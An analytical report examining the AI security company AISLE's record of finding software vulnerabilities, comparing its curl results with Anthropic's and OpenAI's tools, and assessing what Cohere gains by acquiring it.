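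Even 12 per cent leaves thousands of reported flaws without a published fix. Anthropic also has a backlog. In October, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. AISLE's record in curl looks far better, but curl is a single, unusually well-run project that chose to work with the company. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, many of which may have had nobody free to read them.

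## What has AISLE found, and who checked it?

On 14 October 2026, the day before Cohere announced the letter of intent, AISLE reported that it had passed 500 "validated" CVEs in more than 100 codebases. Cohere repeated the figure, describing it as the work of AISLE's first year out of stealth. The total is believable, and most of the CVEs date from a time when AISLE could not assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software. The severity of the flaws is harder to judge, and it is unclear who checked the largest batch, which appeared in November, after the announcement.

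### How AISLE reached 500

AISLE's total leaves out valid findings that never received a CVE number. In July, AISLE searched FFmpeg, a free program that many online services use to process video and sound, and counted 21 valid findings. Six of them received CVE numbers.

One kind of mistake can also produce many CVEs. On 10 November, AISLE listed 26 FFmpeg flaws in which the program can reveal old data because it uses memory it has not filled or cleared. These flaws are in different parts of the code and presumably need separate fixes, so numbering them separately is reasonable. But once a scanner has found a few such mistakes, the rest are probably easier to find.

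AISLE took about eight months to make its first 205 discoveries and only five more months to pass 500. Its *CVE Hub* showed 205 on 12 May 2026. AISLE listed 231 in 57 projects on 11 June and 261 in 67 projects on 7 July. By 9 September, it had reached 381 CVEs in 105 projects.

AISLE's page of 10 November also lists 43 CVEs for July, 71 for August, 66 for September, 87 for October and 142 for the first ten days of November. Adding these to the September total, with a little overlap, suggests about 530 CVEs at the end of October and about 670 by 10 November. These totals are consistent with the claim of 500 in mid-October.

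The months show when the flaws were published, and AISLE may have found them much earlier. Projects often hold back several fixes and release them together, so a jump in the count can reflect a project's release schedule as much as AISLE's speed.

Other people were finding more flaws too. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from an AI research group, shows 7,815 new CVEs across the whole catalogue in June and 17,004 in October. AISLE's monthly count grew faster, from 20 to 87, but still made up only about one in every 200 of October's entries.

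AISLE's findings are less evenly spread than "more than 100 codebases" suggests. Of the 142 CVEs in early November, 125 were in FFmpeg. In October, curl and sssd, a login service for Linux computers, accounted for 39 of the 87. Many other projects have a single entry. On its earlier pages, AISLE called all of them "projects secured", which is too strong because a project with one repaired flaw may still have many others.

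The "first year" is approximate as well. AISLE's list includes a flaw in NASA's CryptoLib dated 23 September 2025, about three weeks before the launch, and AISLE reported its first three OpenSSL CVEs the same month. If the 500 covers the whole list, the period is closer to thirteen months than twelve, though a few early entries make little difference to a total this large.

### The OpenSSL release

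AISLE is best known for finding all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026. It reported them during the previous autumn and winter, according to its account, which Schneier quoted.

Fort said in AISLE's press release that AI had discovered all twelve vulnerabilities and that AISLE's research team had validated them. According to AISLE's account of the release, OpenSSL's maintainers then did their own validation and refined the patches. The account lists Fort and three colleagues among the researchers involved.

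Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* reported that the twelve flaws ranged from high to low severity and that some had been in the code for decades. At least one could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Another, which OpenSSL rated low severity, could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted, but only in programs that bypass the library's usual interface.

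AISLE also claims 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs "assigned in 2025". Three are from the September 2025 release. The other ten are from the January 2026 release but have 2025 numbers, because the year in a CVE number need not be the year of publication. Those ten are also counted in the "12 of 12", so the total for the two releases is 15.

A third release, in April 2026, brought the total to 20. AISLE says these were 20 of the 23 OpenSSL CVEs published over six months. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and elsewhere had independently reported at least one of the same flaws. Each team can fairly count a shared discovery, so the teams' combined total for a project may exceed the number of flaws.

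Finding every flaw reported in one release depends partly on luck, because other researchers may have reported few at the time. Finding 20 of 23 over three releases is much harder to attribute to luck, especially in a library that specialists have searched for years. It is the best evidence that AISLE's system can find flaws other people miss.

### How serious are the flaws?

On AISLE's list of 9 September, 186 of the 381 CVEs (49 per cent) had high or critical scores. The share was almost exactly the same in the catalogue as a whole, where Epoch AI's monthly figures for September 2025 to August 2026 add up to about 73,900 CVEs, 49 per cent of them high or critical. By score, the flaws AISLE found are about as serious as anyone else's, although many were in code that other people had already searched hard.

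OpenSSL's team rated all the April findings low severity, as AISLE acknowledged in its article on the 20 flaws. But AISLE's September list gives four OpenSSL flaws from the April release a CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as high and puts them among the 186.

Both ratings can be reasonable. A CVSS base score describes what an attacker could do to a program that uses the vulnerable feature. A maintainer can also consider how many programs use that feature, as OpenSSL did with the January flaw that left a few bytes unencrypted. The maintainer's rating is often more useful for deciding what to fix first.

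Scores also depend on the version of the scoring rules. AISLE's *CVE-2026-75141*, its page on one FFmpeg flaw, gives 8.5 under version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3.1. Both scores are in the high band, but a similar gap could move another flaw into a different band. Some scores arrive late. Six curl flaws on AISLE's July list had no score yet, and all six later scored high or critical.

AISLE's pages also contain a few errors. In May, its *CVE Hub* listed a flaw in Oracle's MySQL with a score of 9.9, which is critical, but labelled it "medium". The September list attributes a flaw in a component of the Apache web server to GnuTLS, an unrelated encryption library. These errors hardly affect the totals, but they are a reason to look up individual flaws in the official catalogue.

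AISLE's newest FFmpeg findings are less severe than its earlier ones. It published 13 FFmpeg CVEs in July and August, and 12 of them had high or critical scores. It published 125 more in November, of which 34 were high, none was critical, and most were medium.

A severity score does not show how many people run the affected code. Some of the November flaws exist only in 32-bit versions of FFmpeg, and one only on Android. Others affect formats that few people still use, such as Flash Screen Video. A medium-severity flaw in a format used on every phone could matter more than a high-severity flaw in a format from an old computer game.

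The age of a flaw is a similarly mixed signal. In August, AISLE reported an FFmpeg flaw that had lasted 19 years despite repeated automated tests and expert reviews, which suggests it was hard to find. But AISLE also wrote that all of that month's FFmpeg flaws were in "less-traveled" parts of the program, so fewer people may have been looking there, and fewer users would have been at risk.

A CVE count also does not show whether attackers have exploited a flaw, and AISLE's list does not record attacks. If maintainers fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, and users install the fix, the flaw may never harm anybody. AISLE wants that outcome, but it means the number of attacks the company has prevented is unknown.

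CVE counts are also hard to compare between projects, because projects differ in which bugs they assign CVEs to. Epoch AI gives the example of Linux, whose count rose sharply because of a change in record-keeping: it became a numbering authority in February 2024 and then assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. A company that searched Linux after that date could collect CVEs for bugs that another project would have fixed without assigning one.

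### Who assigned the numbers, and who accepted the findings?

Cohere says that maintainers independently review AISLE's findings. A CVE number alone does not prove that they reviewed a finding, because the number may have been assigned by another organization, which since the summer of 2026 may be AISLE itself.

On 22 July, AISLE (2026) announced that it could act as a numbering authority, assigning numbers to flaws in its own products. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed on 6 August that AISLE had joined the authorities the agency oversees, but did not state the scope of AISLE's authority. CyberScoop's *NATO and an AI startup can now name and track software vulnerabilities* pointed out in August that the scope was narrow and excluded the open-source projects AISLE searches.

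On 26 August, AISLE (2026) announced a wider scope that includes flaws it discovers in other people's software if no other authority covers that software. If a project has its own authority, the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* give that authority the first opportunity to assign numbers to flaws within its scope.

As a supervisor, ENISA recruits, trains and manages authorities, and helps ensure that they follow the CVE programme's rules. Its description of the role does not mention checking individual flaws. ENISA is also not wholly independent of AISLE, because the two are partners and AISLE has reviewed the code of an ENISA system for reporting vulnerabilities.

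The wider scope came too late to affect most of the 500. In its article on the August FFmpeg flaws, AISLE put its total at more than 350 CVEs, and other authorities must have numbered almost all of them. AISLE's *CVE Hub* shows who numbered five of the most severe. Oracle numbered the one in MySQL, its own product. GitHub numbered two in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, numbered the other two.

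The Oracle case is the most convincing of these, because a company has little reason to publish a nonexistent flaw in its own product. The same applies to OpenSSL, which assigns the CVE numbers for its own code. Its team accepted and fixed the twelve January flaws, then published them under its own name.

OpenSSL is no longer completely independent of AISLE, however, because it uses the company's tool on incoming code changes. This could make its staff kinder in their public comments about AISLE, but it is unlikely to make them accept false reports of flaws, which would create work for them and make their library look less safe. They also rated the whole April batch low, which did not favour AISLE.

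SUSE, another Linux company, names VulnCheck as the numbering authority for at least one of the six FFmpeg flaws from July. VulnCheck is the security company that later criticised Anthropic's programme for finding flaws. SUSE rates the flaw "important" and marks it as resolved. Ubuntu, a second Linux supplier, also sent its users a fix for several of the July flaws, covered in its September security notice, *USN-8716-1*.

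AISLE reported the seven August flaws through VulnCheck too, and it lists the change to FFmpeg's code that fixed each one. There is good evidence that the bugs behind these 13 CVEs were real and that people outside AISLE handled them, though a maintainer may fix a bug without agreeing that it is dangerous.

AISLE's list gives a number, a score and a one-line description for each of the 125 FFmpeg flaws in November, but it doesn't say who assigned the numbers or identify any fixes. VulnCheck may have assigned them, as it did in the summer. But VulnCheck's earlier role suggests that FFmpeg had no authority to assign numbers itself, and if so, AISLE's wider scope may have allowed AISLE to number the November flaws.

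Under its *CNA Disclosure Policy* (2026), AISLE first confirms and scores a flaw internally, then contacts the maintainer and normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the maintainer doesn't respond, AISLE publishes anyway. So if a program's maintainer has stopped answering email and no other numbering authority covers the program, AISLE could find, confirm, score, number and publish a flaw without anyone outside the company agreeing that it exists.

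Such a rule is reasonable, because a maintainer who never responded could otherwise keep users uninformed indefinitely. FFmpeg's maintainers do respond, and they fixed AISLE's August findings, so most of the November flaws are probably real bugs. It is less clear how many of them deserved a CVE. AISLE counted 28 valid FFmpeg findings in the July and August batches, and 13 of them became CVEs. At that rate, it would have needed about 270 valid findings to produce the 125 CVEs from November. It may have found that many, or whoever assigned the November CVEs may have included bugs that would not have received one in July.

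## Is AISLE better at this than Anthropic and OpenAI?

AISLE has found far more vulnerabilities in curl than Anthropic or OpenAI. By October 2026 it had 35 curl CVEs, more than any other group or individual in the project's history, according to Stenberg. But Anthropic found the most serious curl flaw since 2023. No published test has compared the three companies' systems on the same code under the same conditions, and there is much less evidence outside curl.

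Curl is the best place to compare them because all three companies' tools have searched its code and one small team has judged the results. That team also assigns curl's CVE numbers, so finders can't assign their own. It rates each vulnerability Low, Medium, High or Critical, but gives no CVSS scores because Stenberg doesn't think the team can score them well. Other organisations later add scores that can make a flaw look much more serious. This happened with the six curl flaws on AISLE's July list, which the team seems to have rated only Low or Medium. The team's own ratings are better for comparing finders because the same people rate everyone's reports.

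### The curl record

AISLE was searching curl months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and in autumn 2025 it found five flaws that became CVEs. An AI tool from the security company Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security were also searching the code. Stenberg's blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) estimates that by May 2026 the three tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

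That post was about the first Mythos scan of curl. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model, but it was slow to arrive, so someone who already had access ran the scan for him. The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the curl team accepted one and rated it Low. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

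Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. He saw no sign that it found flaws at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. But he wrote that it might do better on other code, and that the first tools to search curl had many more easy bugs to find.

The post prompted a rush of reports from other researchers. On 24 June, curl 8.21.0 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one release. Four were Medium severity and 14 were Low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. AISLE found six of them, including one that had been in curl since March 2001, the oldest ever reported in the project. Curl's public list, *CVEs*, rates at least four of AISLE's six Low, and the release post on daniel.haxx.se rates another Medium.

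By AISLE's count, the next most successful AI security organisation found three of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. The one found with Anthropic's model is probably the Mythos flaw from May, which Stenberg had planned to publish with this release.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. He wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and Codex Security "shows an empty list". Zeropath had nothing new either. AISLE says it then ran its system on curl. The next day, Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29", before the team had finished reviewing the results.

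Within days, the curl team had accepted six of AISLE's reports as vulnerabilities, all rated low severity. It fixed them in curl 8.22.0 on 2 September. According to a September 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, that release came with ten CVEs, nine in curl and one in wcurl, a companion download tool. AISLE did not report the only medium-severity flaw among the nine.

AISLE's biggest batch came on 14 October, when curl 8.23.0 fixed 18 more of its findings.

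| When the flaws were found or fixed | AISLE's CVEs | All CVEs in the release | Most serious flaw in the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found in autumn 2025 | 5 | – | – |
| 24 June 2026 (curl 8.21.0) | 6 | 18 | Medium; AISLE found at least one of the four |
| 2 September 2026 (curl 8.22.0) | 6 | 10 | Medium; not found by AISLE |
| 14 October 2026 (curl 8.23.0) | 18 | 24, by AISLE's count | High; found by Anthropic |
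| Total | 35 | | |

The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 17 November, according to Stenberg. AISLE had found at least 37 per cent of them, counting only the 30 CVEs from June to October, but other people may have found more than half.

### Two different 24s

Accounts of the October release use the number 24 in two easily confused ways. AISLE's blog post about its curl audit credits the audit with 24 CVEs, six from September and 18 from the October release. All 24 are AISLE's, and with six from June and five from 2025, they bring its total to 35.

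AISLE's customer story about curl gives 24 as the total number of CVEs in the October release, including those found by others, and Cohere uses the figure in the same way. That total may well be right, but on 7 October, a week before the release, Stenberg wrote that 22 vulnerabilities were pending. The team may have added two in the last week, or the larger figure may include flaws in companion tools such as wcurl, which Stenberg counted separately in September. AISLE found 75 per cent of the flaws if the total was 24 and 82 per cent if it was 22.

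Stenberg reported the rivals' zero in August, before the September release, in which AISLE had six CVEs. BetaKit's coverage of the deal adds to the confusion by setting that zero beside the October release. Readers could easily conclude that Mythos and Codex Security had searched the code before the October release and missed everything AISLE found. AISLE's customer story also wrongly dates the first Mythos scan to June, although Stenberg published the result on 11 May.

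### The worst flaw was Anthropic's find

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with the company's OSS Scanner. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it High and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Curl had published only two other High vulnerabilities since 2021, the more recent in 2023. Stenberg said the new flaw was among the worst in curl in a long time, though he thought a successful attack was unlikely in practice.

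None of AISLE's 35 CVEs seems to have been rated High. Curl had no other High flaws between 2023 and October 2026, and Stenberg described the rest of the October batch as less serious. One High flaw can matter more to users than 18 lesser ones. The maintainers changed their schedule because of this one, while AISLE's August findings went out with a release already planned.

The zero findings in August came from one setup on one day, and the discovery shows that Anthropic could do better. Mythos had found nothing more, but three weeks later Anthropic found a High-severity flaw with a different service, OSS Scanner. Stenberg didn't know which model OSS Scanner uses, so the difference might lie in the model, the software around it or the person using it.

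AISLE probably missed the flaw too. It says it searched the full codebase in late August. The curl team would have had little reason to rush out a release unless the flaw was in versions people were already using, so the faulty code was most likely there when AISLE searched.

### How fair was the August comparison?

AISLE calls the August result "unusually clean", and in some ways it was. Stenberg had published the rivals' score of zero before AISLE sent its reports, so AISLE could not have picked a weak result to compare itself with afterwards. The search used live code, so no model could have memorised the answers. Curl's team decided which reports were real. AISLE also searched last, after the flaws that several capable tools could find had been removed, which makes its 29 new reports more impressive.

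The dates show that the zero came before AISLE's reports, but only AISLE says that it started searching after Stenberg's post. Its engineers had been working on curl for most of a year and reported three of the six vulnerabilities on the same day as the post, so they may already have had some findings or suspicions. In that case, AISLE would still have found flaws that the others had missed, but it would have taken months of work.

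The phrase "any more" is a bigger problem, because Mythos had already found flaws in curl and the maintainers had been fixing them. A tool that has checked the same code several times, with each flaw it found now fixed, will probably find nothing on the next pass. A new tool may then find several flaws at once without being the better tool. A fair test would run both on the original code. AISLE's claim in its headline that OpenAI and Anthropic found "zero" is true for late August but not for the whole year.

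The order of the searches has put each side at a disadvantage at different times. In May, Mythos searched code that AISLE, Zeropath and Codex Security had been cleaning up for eight to ten months. In August, the order put AISLE at a disadvantage. In September and November, Anthropic's scanner searched after AISLE and still found vulnerabilities. The simplest explanation for these results is that the tools find partly different flaws, so a project gains from using more than one.

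The amount of effort behind the companies' results also differed. Several AISLE engineers had worked on curl at length, while the May scan with Mythos was a one-off run by a third party. Stenberg wrote at the time that he wouldn't have had much time to try different prompts himself. Nobody has published what the August searches cost or how long the rivals' tools ran.

AISLE says it made important improvements to its system in late summer 2026, around the time of the August search and the audit. Which version of Mythos Stenberg used in August is not public, so the comparison may have been between a newly upgraded AISLE system and a model from the spring.

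It is also hard to say what counts as an Anthropic or OpenAI finding. In October, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in recent months, all involving AI. In its June count, AISLE attributed only 11 of the 18 CVEs to itself, the next organisation and the two labs' models. Some of the people who found the other seven may have used Claude or GPT models without saying so.

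AISLE may also have used Anthropic's models on curl in August. It has worked with them before and has not said which models it ran. If it did use them, the result would support AISLE's "system over model" argument, because AISLE would have got more out of a rival's models than the rival's own tool did. But AISLE's lead would then depend partly on technology it buys from a competitor, which could build a better system of its own.

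Finally, all six August vulnerabilities were rated Low severity. AISLE acknowledged this and explained that the flaws left in curl tend to occur in unusual configurations, where they do little harm. The result shows that AISLE could find flaws in code that other tools had searched thoroughly. It is weak evidence of who would find more in an ordinary company's software, which nobody has searched as thoroughly and where serious flaws are probably much easier to find.

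### Anthropic's 45 reports in November

Curl gave Anthropic another chance at the end of October, when the maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for OSS Scanner. This led to the 45 reports of 5 November. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them Medium and the other 44 Low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

The five that the curl team confirmed included the Medium one, which it downgraded to Low. The team classed 36 other reports as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. Stenberg said the remaining report was completely wrong because it had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

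Curl confirmed 11 per cent of Anthropic's reports (5 of 45). By early September, it had confirmed 21 per cent of AISLE's August batch (6 of 29). The two rates aren't comparable, even though AISLE's looks almost twice as good.

The main reason is that curl had become stricter about what counts as a Low-severity vulnerability. In October, Stenberg complained that AI models kept finding strange sequences of actions or combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. In other cases, the fault would appear every time, so a developer would notice it immediately. He argued that giving such cases a CVE protects no users and makes work for everyone who has to respond. The team had judged AISLE's August reports before he announced the stricter standard.

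A slightly different standard would be enough to close the gap. If five more of Anthropic's 36 ordinary bugs had counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, Anthropic's rate would have been 22 per cent. Some of AISLE's six might also have failed the new standard, since they were in the kind of unusual configuration that the team now looks at more sceptically.

AISLE's rate may also have risen since September. AISLE counts the August and October findings as one audit, so some of the 18 October CVEs may have come from the 23 August reports that had no CVE at first. If all 18 did, the rate would be 83 per cent. However, AISLE says in its customer story that the team judged the rest of the batch to be valid low-level bugs, apart from the one false alarm, so the true rate is probably much closer to 21 per cent.

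Even the figure of 29 is uncertain, because Stenberg posted it on 25 August but AISLE dates three of the six accepted reports to 26 and 27 August. AISLE may have sent a list first and filed the formal reports later, or some of the six may not have been among the 29. It is also unclear whether AISLE presented all 29 as vulnerabilities. If it presented some as ordinary bugs, a like-for-like comparison would also count Anthropic's 23 separate bugs, which would lower Anthropic's rate to 7 per cent (5 of 68).

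Anthropic's scanner also searched curl after AISLE's audit had led to 24 CVEs, and Stenberg had pointed out in May that new flaws get harder to find as the team fixes the old ones. Confirmation rates depend on how cautious the sender is, since a company that sent only its surest finding could score 100 per cent. In May, one of Mythos's five claims was confirmed. That 20 per cent rate is almost the same as AISLE's in August.

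A more useful measure is the share of reports that pointed to a real problem of any kind, which was similar for the two companies. It was 91 per cent for Anthropic (41 of 45) and 97 per cent for AISLE (28 of 29). But Anthropic's reports often overstated how serious the problems were. Stenberg wrote that they were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's batch, compared with about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in 2026, though the higher bar accounts for some of the difference.

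This difference matters to the maintainers because they must do a security assessment of every report that claims a vulnerability, even if it only needs a normal bug fix. Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if its findings stayed so trivial. He has repeatedly praised AISLE's work with the project. However, AISLE's staff discuss their findings with the team, while Anthropic's reports arrived in an automated email, so he was partly comparing the service each company provided.

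OpenAI's record in curl is harder to assess. Codex Security was one of the three tools behind the early bug fixes, but Stenberg did not say how many came from each. By AISLE's count, OpenAI's models then accounted for one CVE in June, and Codex Security's list was empty in August. The list may have been empty because the tool had searched the latest code and found nothing, or because the maintainers had dealt with everything on it. The curl project has published no test of OpenAI's tool as detailed as its accounts of Mythos and OSS Scanner.

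### Evidence beyond curl

In June, AISLE first used the curl results to compare itself with the large AI companies. It wrote that its system could "outperform frontier models" (the most advanced models) "at a fraction of the cost". Later in the same article, it claimed only that well-built systems "rival" such models. The weaker claim was easier to defend at the time, because AISLE knew curl well when it found its six CVEs, while Mythos had just scanned it for the first time. AISLE did not say what either search of curl had cost.

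The best independent support from another project comes from Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux maintainer, who replied to Stenberg's post of the 0–29 score, "I'm seeing the same for Linux as well." He sees many reports about Linux and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Linux is also far larger than curl and has different code, so his experience suggests that AISLE's August success was more than luck with one project.

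But his short reply on social media gave no numbers. "The same" could mean that AISLE was finding many flaws in Linux after Mythos had stopped finding any, or just that AISLE was sending a lot of good reports. He didn't say how many of those reports became CVEs or how serious they were.

Josh Bressers, the podcast host who interviewed Baloo, also thinks AISLE is ahead. He wrote in his notes for the September episode that AISLE's scanner was outperforming most existing ones, "like Mythos". He follows open-source security closely, but he was introducing a guest and cited no test.

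The widest comparison is the Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, a University of California, Berkeley ranking of how well AI agents find real software vulnerabilities on their own. In June, it ranked AISLE first overall and first in three of its eight categories. In July, AISLE led in five categories, Brejlová reports in *Český Aisle našel více kritických zranitelností než Anthropic*.

In the ranking's earlier count, AISLE had 205 CVEs covering 73 types of weakness, including 20 of the 25 that the American non-profit MITRE lists as the most common and serious. This range shows that AISLE had not built up its total by finding one kind of mistake over and over. In the July ranking, AISLE had 30 flaws with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, and Anthropic came second with 29.

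Brejlová's article, which is based on an announcement by AISLE, does not explain how the researchers collect their data or check that an AI agent worked alone. Judging by the figures, they count published vulnerabilities rather than test the systems against each other. The total of 205 matches the one on AISLE's *CVE Hub* in May, so some of the data may come from the companies' own lists.

If so, the ranking measures how many flaws each company has found and made public. That number depends on the company's skill, but also on how much code it searched, how much it spent and how quickly maintainers published their fixes. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws that still have no published fix, and a count of public CVEs would miss many of them.

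AISLE's lead in critical flaws is also too small to mean much, because rescoring one of its flaws from 9.0 to 8.9 would leave the two companies tied.

The July standings are also out of date. Since then, AISLE's total has more than doubled, and Anthropic's public ledger has grown by thousands of entries. AISLE may have extended its lead, or maintainers may have fixed and published enough of Anthropic's findings to put Anthropic ahead.

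## What does Cohere gain from AISLE?

Cohere gains a security product that can already run inside a customer's own network, as Cohere's other products do. It also gains researchers who will help train its models. But Cohere has promised customers much more than AISLE had built.

### What Cohere Cyber is to sell

In October, Cohere presented Cohere Cyber as a global business that will help companies and governments secure their AI systems. Its intended customers include operators of critical infrastructure and companies in heavily regulated industries.

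The announcement lists five benefits for customers. None of them mentions finding flaws in code, which is AISLE's speciality, but later in the announcement Cohere says it wants to make finding and fixing vulnerabilities a continuous service.

| What Cohere expects to improve | What AISLE already had |
| --- | --- |
| Security and threat detection | A firewall for software packages, new in October 2026 |
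| Governance and monitoring of AI agents | No known product |
| Protection of sensitive data and critical systems | A scanner that finds flaws in the software holding the data |
| Secure deployment in private clouds, on a customer's premises and behind air gaps | Snapshot and the full AISLE platform |
| AI systems that identify, rank and respond to new threats | Discovery, triage and patching of flaws in code |

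Private deployment has the firmest basis, because AISLE launched Snapshot four months before the deal. Threat detection and agent monitoring differ from AISLE's usual work of finding flaws in code. In the earlier calendar example, a scanner reads the program's code and finds that one page never checks the guest list, perhaps before anyone has attacked it. Threat detection watches the program while it runs, and might raise an alarm because one visitor has opened 4,000 calendars in an hour. Agent monitoring watches an AI agent that has permission to use the program. If that agent reads someone's appointments and emails them to the wrong person, the code may have no flaws and no outsider has broken in.

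AISLE had begun to work on threat detection. On 21 October, someone published a version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, that contained hidden code for stealing login details. AISLE says its new firewall caught this within three minutes. But the firewall checks packages that developers are about to use, so it wouldn't detect an intruder already inside a bank's network.

Agent monitoring looks like the biggest gap. AISLE has reported many flaws in the AI agent OpenClaw, but it found them through ordinary scanning of the agent's code. BetaKit noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents involving their AI, which helps explain the demand for monitoring. Cohere sells agents through its North platform and could build monitoring into it without AISLE's scanner. AISLE's founders also know threat detection from Avast, whose antivirus software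 detected threats on customers' computers. So Cohere has people who could develop these products, but they still have much of the work to do.

### The argument from control

A company that wants AI to search its code must either send the code to an AI provider or run the model on its own systems. In an X post quoted by BetaKit, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang argued that too many defenders must choose between securing their systems and exposing their intellectual property and telemetry (records of what their computers are doing) to a provider that does "zero data-retention" only "performatively".

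Zero data retention is a promise not to store a customer's text after the model has answered. Zhang named no provider and, in the passage BetaKit quoted, gave no evidence that any had broken such a promise. But a customer can't easily check whether a provider has kept it.

Vlček made the case at more length in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* (June 2026). Even if the provider is honest, someone may intercept the code or break into the provider's computers. The provider may change its policy, or a government may order it to hand over the code. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from companies within their jurisdiction even if the servers are abroad. Source code is particularly sensitive because an attacker who obtains it can search it for flaws too.

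According to AISLE's blog, Vlček published that post on 11 June, a day after the company announced Snapshot. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic shut down its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide, three days after their release. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, and Anthropic could not easily tell them apart from other users in real time.

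The shutdown therefore can't have prompted the 11 June post or the launch of Snapshot. It did prompt a second post on 14 June, *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, in which Vlček wrote that "capability you don't control is capability you can lose". Fort's post about having "Mythos" at home followed on 17 June. Fort said he had told officials at NATO headquarters three weeks before the shutdown that, if they relied on one American company, a single government order could take away their defences. AISLE was already making this argument before Anthropic's shutdown gave it an example.

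Cohere used the same example on 17 June, when Gomez (2026) cited the restriction of Anthropic's models in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* as proof that countries depend too heavily on a few technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported the following week that he wanted democracies to stop renting critical AI from foreign providers. The two companies were making much the same sales pitch four months before they announced a deal.

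The shutdown is good evidence that customers can lose access to a model overnight, but weaker evidence that they need to own one. Access returned after a few weeks, according to AISLE's *Your Security Program Shouldn’t Depend on Geopolitics You Can’t Control*. Security Boulevard's *When the Frontier Blinks* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic and government officials appeared to disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Vlček, Anthropic also said other widely available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar security work. A team whose tools worked with several models could have switched to another one.

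Switching between American providers might not always be enough. AISLE says the US government has intervened in OpenAI's releases as well, and one order could cover several companies. A model on the customer's own machines would keep running, though it would slowly go out of date if the supplier could no longer send new versions.

Snapshot, AISLE's one-time audit, gives customers less control than the argument implies. For a flat fee, AISLE helps the customer set it up, then removes all of its software after the audit. The customer's data stays in place, but the customer is left without a scanner and needs AISLE again for the next audit. The full platform, which AISLE sells for continuous use, fits the argument better.

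### What do rivals offer?

Vlček said the terms for Fable 5 required prompts and outputs to be retained for safety monitoring. The rule also applied on Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, where both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required customers to share data with the provider. A bank that searched its code with Fable 5 could therefore have left records of its suspected flaws outside its control. Vlček was describing a competitor, but his complaint is specific and more persuasive than Zhang's. Such rules do have a purpose, though, because a provider that keeps no prompts or outputs will find it harder to notice a customer using its model to attack others.

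Many companies may be content with something between an ordinary online service and an air gap. The options Vlček lists include running models in the customer's Amazon account or in a "sovereign cloud", where the data and the management of the service stay within one jurisdiction. He warned that the CLOUD Act could still apply to the Amazon option, but a retailer that mostly wants to keep its code out of an AI company's training data may not mind.

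Other suppliers also offer private deployment. According to Sacra's *Self-Hosted Air-Gapped Unlocks Regulated Verticals*, the code-review company CodeRabbit sells a version that runs on customers' premises, and its rival Greptile offers air-gapped deployment with the customer's choice of model. GitLab, whose software stores and manages code, lets customers run its AI assistant on their own servers. Cisco promotes its own security models with almost the same warning about sensitive data leaving the customer's premises.

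Some defenders could do without such a supplier. The researcher behind the APNIC findings used an open-source framework he had built, and his models included the open-weight GLM 5.1. NVIDIA and its partners promise in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* to build and share open security tools. A large bank with good engineers could assemble a system from such parts, though most organisations would rather buy one.

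The acquisition lets Cohere sell private deployment together with AISLE's record of finding flaws. But AISLE earned that record on open-source code, where it could choose its own models and computers. An air-gapped customer can use only the models and computers inside its isolated network. The Next Web pointed out that AISLE did not say in its launch announcement whether Snapshot finds fewer flaws on a customer's premises than AISLE's cloud service does.

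AISLE also argues that ownership saves money, because once a company has bought the hardware, it pays almost nothing for each extra scan. But the chips are expensive, and they are a poor bargain if they run only one audit every three months. AISLE's *Sovereign AI Cybersecurity Systems Are More Cost-Efficient Than Frontier Models* concedes that online services are often cheaper for occasional work on data that isn't sensitive.

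### Security problems as training material

Cohere wrote in October that it would explore how "difficult, verifiable security problems" can help evaluate and improve its future models. Fort, who now works with the team that trains those models, is the obvious person to connect security research with model training.

If a model claims that a program has a flaw, someone can often check by running the program to see whether it malfunctions. If the model then writes a fix, the malfunction should disappear and the rest of the program should still work. Developers can automate these checks and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that pass. Summaries are harder to check this way because people may disagree about whether one is good. Cohere's announcement doesn't name a training method, but reinforcement learning is commonly used for problems with checkable answers.

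New flaws also make good test questions, because a model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic began testing Mythos Preview, announced in April, on finding zero-days in real software when the model had become too capable for most of the company's existing security tests.

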